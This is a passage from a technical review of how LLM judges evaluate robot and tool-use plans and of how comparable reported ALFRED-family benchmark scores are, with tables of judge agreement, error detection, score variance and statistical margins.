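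*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge to evaluate plans for using software tools, but the judge's instructions are to check for "solvability" and not "similarity". The judge receives an expert plan as an example of one approach that works. It returns a verdict, a grade from 0 to 1 and a list of errors in six categories, such as a missing subtask or a misused tool. In a version of the test where tools have prices, the prompt requires full marks for a valid plan that is cheaper or shorter than the expert's.

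*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models 699 questions about images, 230 of them on planning. Some of the scenes come from a household simulator. Because many questions have several correct answers, 486 of the 699 come with a hint for the language model that judges the answers, for example that two steps can swap places or that an object has another name. The judge gets the stored answer, the hint and the model's answer, but not the question or the images, and returns only "True" or "False". Its prompt forbids accepting anything that the stored answer and hint don't support, so a good plan that neither covers should fail.

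A judge can also work without a reference plan. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) applies such a judge to household chores from TEACh, a dataset in which one person directs another by typed chat. The judge gets the goal and a list of actions. It comments on every action, marks those the plan should drop and lists any that are missing.

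The table shows what each set of instructions would give for Plans A and B if the judge applied it correctly.

| Study | Kind of plan in the study | Reference plan in the prompt? | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues | Robot arm at a table | Yes | 2 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| Athrey and colleagues | Software tools | Yes | No match, 3/11 of positions | No match, 8/11 of positions |
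| Sun and colleagues | Software tools | Yes | Correct | Incorrect, missing subtask |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers about images, some of simulated homes | Yes, often with a hint | Correct only if the hint allows it | Incorrect |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Household chores | No | No errors | Missing the heating step |

With the position-by-position instructions, Plan B still gets the higher partial score. The judge without a reference plan might criticize the expert plan, because the trip to the counter with the knife is unnecessary.

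### How often judges agree with people

The most detailed comparison of language-model judges with people uses the software-tool plans. Sun and colleagues labelled 720 plans by hand, apparently 60 from each of 12 models, and had five language models judge the same plans. They also tested the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, without showing it the expert plan.

The published percentages imply that people rated 413 plans as correct and 307 as incorrect. The last two columns of the table are reconstructed from those percentages.

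| Judge | Agreement with people | Incorrect plans accepted, of 307 | Correct plans rejected, of 413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 44 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.6% | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 28 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 114 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.1% | 88 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro without the expert plan | 80.8% | 96 | 42 |

Gemini 3 Pro accepted about one in seven incorrect plans when it had the expert plan, and more than twice as many without it. GPT-5 agreed with people slightly less often overall but accepted fewer incorrect plans, so it would be the better choice when the main goal is to catch failures.

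Gemini 3 Pro also accepted a higher share of plans than people did for 10 of the 12 planners, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The size of this bias varied between planners, so it could change their ranking. People rated 48.3% of GPT-4o's plans and 50.0% of Qwen3-VL-235B's as correct, while the judge accepted 55.0% and 51.7%. The human ratings differ by only one plan out of 60, so they don't show which planner was better, but the judge's larger gap in the other direction could mislead a reader.

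A judge might also favour its own plans. Gemini 3 Pro overrated its own plans by 3.3 points (two plans) and Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans by 6.7 points. This is some evidence against strong self-preference, but 60 plans per model are too few to rule out a small effect.

On *Plan-Bench*, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with people on all 200 responses that Feng and colleagues checked. The responses came from three models of different strengths, and 133 of them had hints. Only 66 were answers to planning questions, so the true rate of disagreement on such answers could still be about 4%.

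The perfect score is partly due to the judge having an easier job. Sun and colleagues' judge often had to work out whether an unfamiliar approach would succeed, which leaves more room for disagreement. Here, the people had the same stored answers and hints as the judge, so the check shows that the judge applied them as people did. It doesn't show whether the hints cover every good plan.

### Finding errors in household plans

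Of these studies, only Hariharan and colleagues checked a judge on complete household action sequences. They hand-labelled the errors in 100 TEACh episodes containing 1,408 actions. People had taken these actions while controlling the robot, so the judges were tested on human mistakes.

Recall is the share of the labelled errors that the judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were justified. If a plan has ten errors and the judge raises eight objections, six of them justified, its recall is 60% and its precision 75%. The table gives the results of a single pass.

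| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Program with fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

All four language models found at least three times as many errors as the rule-based program. Hariharan and colleagues then had a second model revise each plan in response to the judge's comments and returned it to the judge, for up to five rounds. With Gemini 2.5 in both roles, recall rose to 89% and precision to 99%.

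No judge achieved both the top recall (90%) and the top precision (100%) reported in the paper's abstract. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall when DeepSeek-R1 revised the plans, but its precision was 80%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as a judge, but never found more than 68% of the errors.

The judges were good at detecting obvious problems, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, or slicing bread for a sandwich without assembling it. They often missed inefficiencies spread over many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it.

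The judges also flagged some valid actions. In one episode, where the goal was to set the dinner table, the person put a plate on the table, then picked up a second plate and put it there too. A judge marked the second pick-up for removal. The text called each plate only "Plate", so it could equally have described someone lifting the first plate and putting it back, which people in TEACh sometimes do. A separate identifier for each plate would have made the difference clear.

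These results don't directly measure how well a judge can tell whether a plan works. An unnecessary action counts as an error even if the chore succeeds, and the published recall combines unnecessary actions with missing ones. A judge could therefore have high recall because it flags unnecessary pick-ups, and still fail to flag the missing heating step in Plan B.

### When the judge can't solve the task

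A language model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution either. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to their own evaluation, which covers classical planning puzzles and scheduling problems. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan agreed with a stored answer. It solved only 24% of the meeting-planning problems itself, but accepted 85.3% of the stronger GPT-5.4's answers to the same kind of problem.

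The usual reply is that checking a solution is easier than finding one, especially with a correct answer for comparison. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement fell from 92.2% to 80.8% without the expert plan, which supports this. In the potato task, a judge doesn't need to write a plan to notice that Plan B never heats the slice.

Judging a plan by comparing it with a stored answer depends on that answer being a good guide. La Malfa and colleagues found calendar problems with several valid solutions but only one stored answer. In the trip-planning problems, the stored answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. A judge that compares a plan with such an answer may reject a sensible itinerary.

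### Different verdicts on the same plans

The verdict can also change when the same model judges the same plan again. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same outputs three times and measured the gap between the highest and lowest success rates. They tested outputs from GPT-5.4 alone and from their own system, in which language models write the PDDL and a planning program finds the plan. The table shows four of the seven tasks and the average over all seven.

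| Task | GPT-5.4 alone: success | Gap between judgings | With planning program: success | Gap between judgings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 6 points | 90.0% | 10 points |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 10 points | 100% | 0 points |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 12 points | 81.3% | 8 points |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 2 points | 3.3% | 6 points |
| Average gap, all seven tasks | | 6.8 points | | 3.7 points |

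On meeting planning, GPT-5.4 alone leads by 4 points, but each method's score differed by more than that between rounds of judging, so a single round could easily have put the other method ahead. On logistics, the difference of about 50 points is far too large for the judge's inconsistency to explain.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using several judges, as ALRM does. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

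0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The real gain is probably smaller, because the same plans tend to be difficult for different language models. If all three fail to detect the missing heating step, voting doesn't help.

ALRM also sets each judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This should make the verdicts more repeatable, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Repeated judging measures only the random part of the error, so it can't replace comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

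### Whether the reference plan sways the judge

A judge given the reference plan might reward copying, even if its prompt allows other approaches. Sun and colleagues checked for this by separating correct plans that followed the expert's approach from those that took a different one.

| Judge | Rejected, of 213 that followed the expert | Rejected, of 54 that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 (1.9%) | 4 (7.4%) |
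| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 (4.2%) | 3 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 (9.9%) | 2 (3.7%) |

Gemini 3 Pro rejected a larger share of the plans that differed from the reference, as one would expect if the reference swayed it. GPT-5 rejected a smaller share. There were only 54 such plans, so a few different verdicts would change these comparisons, but all three judges accepted more than 90% of them. That is encouraging for plans like Plan A, if the result carries over from software tools to kitchen tasks.

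There is no similar breakdown for incorrect plans, so it isn't clear how well the judges handle a near-copy such as Plan B. A judge could easily overlook a missing eleventh step when the other ten are familiar. The expert plan clearly helped Gemini 3 Pro reject bad plans overall, but the 44 it still accepted may include many near-copies.

### Comparing verdicts with outcomes

Human ratings are also imperfect. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that labelling an action as necessary or unnecessary involves subjective judgement. Someone who reads a plan without seeing the room also can't tell, for example, whether the counter is full. A judge that agrees closely with people can therefore stand in for a human reader, but that reader may also be wrong about whether the plan would work.

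Sun and colleagues provide some evidence, again from software tools, that a model's criticism can improve outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro criticised plans for 200 tasks in each of two test environments without revealing the solution. Each planner revised its plan once, and the researchers ran both versions. All three planners did better with the revised plans.

But the judged scores rose much more than task performance. In τ²-bench, one of the two environments, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans judged correct went from 43.0% to 83.5%, while its average reward for completing tasks went from 0.62 to 0.69. Mistakes in carrying out the plans probably account for some of the difference. The planner had also revised its plans in response to criticism based on the same grading scheme, which could have raised the judged score without improving the plans as much in practice.

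For ALFRED, the closest case is GraphThink, which measured plan accuracy partly with an LLM judge. Its plan accuracy was about 28 points higher than the complete agent's task success. The judge may have accepted some bad plans, or the controller may have failed to carry out good ones, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

None of the validation studies above compares a judge's verdicts on ALFRED plans with what happens in the simulator. Researchers could run the judged plans with ready-made skills, such as those in LoTa-Bench, and count how often the verdict matches the final state. They could also delete one essential step from each of several hundred reference plans, as in Plan B, and count how many of the incomplete plans the judge accepts.

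## Comparing agents by their ALFRED scores

On ALFRED's official test, agents completed less than 1% of the tasks in unseen rooms in 2019 and about 61% in 2026. People completed 91% in Shridhar and colleagues' trial of 100 directives. But papers also report "ALFRED" scores from other tests, some much easier. Even the official score is weak evidence of how well an agent plans.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

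Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University won the first ALFRED challenge in 2020 with a score of 4.5%, according to the challenge page, compared with 0.4% for the baseline. The table shows later agents' scores on the official test in unseen rooms. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Prompter's score for comparison with its own agent, which revises its plan during the task. A dash means the source doesn't specify the input.

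| Date | Agent | Input | Task success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Baseline | Goal and instructions | 0.4% | ALFRED's challenge page |
| 2020 | Challenge winner | – | 4.5% | ALFRED's challenge page |
| 2021 | FILM | Goal only | 24.46% | *OPEx* |
| 2022 | Prompter | Goal only | 41.53% | Gong and colleagues |
| 2024 | OPEx | Goal only | 41.27% | *OPEx* |
| April 2026 | ESCAPE | Goal only | 56.04% | *ESCAPE* |
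| April 2026 | ESCAPE | Goal and instructions | 60.79% | *ESCAPE* |
| October 2026 | AtomTree | Goal only | 41.20% | Zhai and colleagues |
| 2019 | People | – | 91.0% | Shridhar and colleagues |

AtomTree's score is about the same as Prompter's four years earlier, but Zhai and colleagues did not train it on ALFRED's large set of demonstrations. They list Socratic Planner, at 13.47%, as the best earlier agent without such training.

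Much of the progress since 2021 has not come from better planning. When agents were given only the goal sentence, ESCAPE's task completion rate was 32 percentage points higher than FILM's. ESCAPE uses FILM's language module to interpret the goal, so the gain must come almost entirely from better maps, masks and movement. For example, if ESCAPE notices a closer potato while walking to a distant one, it picks up the closer one instead.

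ESCAPE's 60.79% is the highest score in the table, but claims of the best result need checking. Gong and colleagues also claimed state-of-the-art performance a month later, with 49.23% in seen test rooms, where ESCAPE had reached 65.09%. GraphThink's 68.72%, also from 2026, apparently comes from validation rooms, so it shouldn't be ranked with the test scores.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

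Step-by-step instructions raised ESCAPE's success rate by 4.8 points in unseen test rooms and 3.9 points in seen ones. A comparison between an agent that uses them and one that doesn't could therefore be off by about five points, even if both papers used the official test.

Papers also report scores on different parts of the dataset. Song, Kil and colleagues explain that the leaderboard ranks agents by their scores in unseen test rooms because models tend to memorise the seen ones. But *HELPER-X* (2024) reports results on the validation tasks. So does *PSALM-V* (2025), because it also scores PDDL rules and the test data has no correct rules to compare them with. AtomTree completed 42.39% of the unseen validation tasks, about one percentage point more than on the test tasks, and Socratic Planner completed 15.35%, about two points more. These differences are small, but the unseen validation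 tasks come from only four rooms, and researchers can tune their agents on them.

Agents also differ in how much they train on ALFRED. *FlowPlan* (2025) uses none of the training set, while ESCAPE learned its maps and masks from the expert demonstrations. Comparing their scores would partly measure how much those demonstrations help.

Even scores in the same table can come from different sources. Gong and colleagues, for example, reran CAPEAM, the agent they built on, but copied the other agents' scores from earlier papers.

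### Other tests built from ALFRED

Several tests use ALFRED's rooms or chores but change the input, the actions or the number of tasks.

| Test | Tasks | What the agent receives | Example of a score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test, unseen rooms | 1,529 directives | Colour images | 60.79% (ESCAPE) |
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | Images and feedback on failed actions | 67.0% (RoboAgent) |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 134 | Usually a text description | 97% (GiG) |
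| AgentSpec's ALFRED tasks | 7 | Images and a list of nearby objects | 0.7 (a Qwen3.5-27B agent) |

The highest percentage in this table comes from ALFWorld's text version, which requires the least vision and movement. The agent reads descriptions of the objects it can see and the result of its last action, so it never has to recognise a potato in an image or steer around a chair.

*RoboAgent* collects scores from earlier papers, which show that an agent can do much worse from images than from text. GPT-4o completed 83.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks from text, but only 24.0% of ALFWorld tasks from images. RoboAgent, which is based on a much smaller model trained on ALFRED, completed 94.0% from text and 77.6% from images.

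*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) presents GiG, an agent that stores what it has seen as a graph of objects and their relations. Using Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, GiG completed 97% of tasks in ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED. The same model completed only 61% with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. An ALFWorld score therefore describes a whole agent and can be very misleading as a score for its language model.

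A relative improvement can also be mistaken for a difference in percentage points. *EmbodiSkill* (2026) reports 93.28% on ALFWorld, which is 125 of 134 tasks, and describes this as 31.58% better than GPT-5.2 acting directly. This improvement is relative. GPT-5.2 must have completed 95 tasks, or 70.9%, since 125/95 = 1.3158, so the gap is about 22 percentage points. A gap of 31.58 points would put GPT-5.2 at 61.7%, which no whole number of tasks out of 134 produces.

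*ECOS* (2026) averages ALFWorld success over the six task types, which have between 17 and 31 unseen tasks each. An agent that fails eight of the 134 tasks has a plain success rate of 94.0%. Its average over task types is 92.2% if all eight involve putting away two objects, the smallest group, and 95.7% if all eight involve cleaning, the largest.

#### Scores on EB-ALFRED

EB-ALFRED supplies ready-made skills for walking and handling objects, so its scores are also not comparable with the official test. According to *BrainMem* (2026), it has six groups of 50 tasks, including one for common sense and one for long tasks. *RoboAgent* gives these results in percent:

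| Model or agent | All six groups | Without the long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 67.2 |
| RoboAgent | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| REBP | 35.6 | 41.6 |

The last column follows *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026), which uses only five of the groups and leaves out the long tasks. This barely changes the scores of the large commercial models, but it raises the score of REBP, a smaller model trained for household planning, by six points. REBP completed only 3 of the 50 long tasks.

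*RoboAgent* and *BrainMem* both appeared in April 2026 but used commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 for comparison, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Huang and colleagues tested much newer models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, but on their own selection of 20 ALFRED tasks. Each model could take at most eight turns per task. In one example, the larger of two Qwen models finished a task involving a remote control and a lamp in five turns, while the smaller one used all eight. A limit of 20 turns might have produced a different result.

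A percentage on EB-ALFRED may also count steps instead of tasks. *Vanguard* (2026), which combines a small model with a larger one, reports that the larger model alone chose a successful step 74.2% of the time in one test. If a task needed ten such steps and each had an independent 74.2% chance, the agent would complete the task only 5% of the time:

0.742^10 ≈ 0.05

### How much of a difference could be chance

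An agent's score would change somewhat if researchers drew a different sample of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives this margin for a success rate of 50% and a range for one actual or hypothetical score. The ranges for ALFWorld and AgentSpec use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples and for rates close to 100%.

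| Test | Tasks | Margin at 50% | Example | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test, unseen rooms | 1,529 | ±2.5 points | ESCAPE, 60.79% | 58–63% |
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | ±5.7 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.7% | 62–73% |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 134 | ±8.5 points | GiG, 97% | 93–99% |
| Huang and colleagues' ALFRED tasks | 20 | ±22 points | – | – |
| AgentSpec's ALFRED tasks | 7 | ±37 points | 3 of 7 tasks | 16–75% |

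The first margin is too small because about three directives describe each demonstration. If an agent always succeeded or failed on all three together, the test would contain only about 510 independent tasks, and ESCAPE's margin would grow from 2.4 to 4.2 points. The directives also all come from eight rooms, and the formula doesn't account for how the agent would do in other rooms.

The margin of error for the difference between two agents' scores is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score, if the results are independent. On EB-ALFRED, that is roughly eight points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11-point lead over GPT-4o is therefore probably real, but its lead over RoboAgent is only two tasks out of 300, which is well within the margin.

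Comparing agents task by task can reveal much smaller differences than comparing their overall scores on the same number of tasks. *Vanguard* makes this kind of comparison using individual steps. Its combined system and the larger model had different outcomes on 205 of 1,849 steps, and the combined system did better on 132 of them and worse on 73. This gain of 3.2 percentage points would be barely distinguishable from chance if the two had faced different steps. Because they faced the same steps, the probability of such a split by chance is about 1 in 20,000, although steps from the same episode aren't fully independent. Few ALFRED papers publish results for each task, so readers usually can't make this comparison.

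With seven tasks, one success changes the score by 14 points, so even a large difference means little. *AgentSpec* acknowledges that some of its results may reflect sampling variation, and its tables for GPT-5 mini also disagree. In one, an agent with ReAct and a memory called Dynamic Cheatsheet completes one of the seven tasks, but in another the same combination has a success rate of 0.4. The second table also contains scores of 0.2 and 0.5, which don't match any number of successes out of seven, even after rounding. These scores may come from repeated runs or from a different set of tasks.

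### What high plan accuracy shows

A larger sample would not fix a different weakness of ALFRED, which is that all its tasks follow seven templates. İnan and colleagues argue that planning on ALFRED can therefore be treated as "a simple 7-way classification problem". FILM took advantage of this in 2021 with the template-filling approach that ESCAPE later adopted. For the potato task, its language module has to produce five values:

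| Value | Potato task |
|---|---|
| Task type | Heat & Place |
| Object | Potato |
| Destination | Counter |
| Container to move | None |
| Slice the object? | Yes |

The template then supplies the knife, the microwave and the order of the steps. A programmer has already written into the template that a knife cuts potatoes and that an agent must free its hand before picking up a slice, so the module doesn't need this knowledge.

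"7-way classification" understates the work a little, because the agent also has to choose the objects. With 80 object types, Heat & Place alone has up to 80 × 80 × 2 = 12,800 combinations of object, destination and slicing, though many make no sense. But filling in the values is still much easier than working out a plan. If a module gets each of the five values right 99% of the time, independently, the whole plan is right with probability

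0.99^5 ≈ 0.951

A program that could not plan any chore outside the seven types could therefore reach a plan accuracy of 95%. That score shows that the planner can interpret ALFRED's directives, but not that the agent can carry out the plan, as LLM-Planner's much lower task success already suggested.

Templates can fail even within the seven task types. Gong and colleagues describe a CAPEAM plan in which the agent picks up a sponge without first opening the cabinet that contains it. Their own agent has a language model review the plan and add the missing step. If the agent spends too long looking for a cup but has seen a mug, the language model can also change the target to the mug. A planner needs to make such changes when the right steps depend on the room, but a fixed template can't make them by itself.

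#### Results outside ALFRED

If success on ALFRED reflects general planning ability, agents that do well on it should also do well on similar chores elsewhere. *RoboAgent* tests this with EB-Habitat, a set of household tasks in a different simulator. The table gives task success in percent.

| Model or agent | Trained on ALFRED for this purpose? | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 67.7 | 58.7 |
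| GPT-4o | No | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| RoboAgent | Yes | 67.0 | 22.3 |
| RoboGPT-R1 | Yes | 55.3 | 22.0 |
| REBP | Yes | 35.6 | 20.0 |

RoboAgent practically ties with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on EB-ALFRED but completes far fewer tasks on EB-Habitat. Its small model, with about 3 billion parameters, could be part of the reason. But in *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model of similar size, without special training for these tasks. It completed 19% of tasks on EB-ALFRED and 30% on EB-Habitat. Most of RoboAgent's advantage on EB-ALFRED therefore seems to come from learning ALFRED's particular objects, actions and chores.

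#### What more varied tasks would add

A fixed template is less useful on TEACh, the dataset of chores that people completed while chatting. İnan and colleagues point out that its breakfast task has settings for which dishes to make and how many of each. The starting state also varies more. The knife may be inside a cabinet, or the agent may have to clear the sink before a large plate fits. A cup may already be full when the agent takes over, so filling it again would be a mistake. A planner has to check the state of the room to get these tasks right.

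EB-ALFRED keeps ALFRED's chores but varies the language more. A goal may refer to a ladle as "something for serving soup". When RoboAgent's developers trained it on more varied wording, its score rose from 62.0% to 64.7% on EB-ALFRED but fell from 44.8% to 41.8% on the image version of ALFWorld. They say practice with unusual wording helps less on ALFWorld because its instructions follow a more fixed form. That is plausible, but the changes amount to eight and four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

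Tasks can also require an agent to use its time well. Robotouille, a cooking benchmark, has a version in which the agent can do other work while something cooks. GiG completed 97% of ALFWorld's tasks with Qwen3-235B but 72% of these cooking tasks, while ReAct fell from 61% to 31%. Li, Yan and Mortazavi then let GiG look up successful earlier runs, which raised its cooking score to 82%. A similar improvement would barely show on ALFWorld, because GiG fails only about four tasks there.

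### Whether models have already seen the answers

ALFRED's reference plans have been public since 2020, so language models may have been trained on some of them. This is a particular risk for EB-ALFRED and ALFWorld, because both take their test tasks from ALFRED's validation data, which includes the expert plans. RoboAgent's own training data excludes these tasks, but Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built on, could already have been trained on them.

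DeChant and Bauer found that many validation plans also occur in the training data, which is clear evidence of a related problem for agents trained on ALFRED. The published results provide only indirect evidence about whether general language models have memorised the plans. Using GPT-4o without worked examples, Socratic Planner matched 11% of the Stack & Place plans. If GPT-4o had memorised the plans and could recall them from the goal, it should have done much better. This is evidence against extensive memorisation by GPT-4o, but newer models may have memorised more.

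Memorised plans would help most with exact match, where a model gets credit for repeating the expert's detours. They would help less on the official test, because the agent still has to find the objects and mark them in the image.

Researchers could test for memorisation by checking how often a model matches expert choices that it has no way to infer. For example, suppose the expert leaves the knife on the counter in half of similar tasks. If a model given only the goal sentence matches the expert's choice 80% of the time over several hundred tasks, it has very probably memorised some of the plans.
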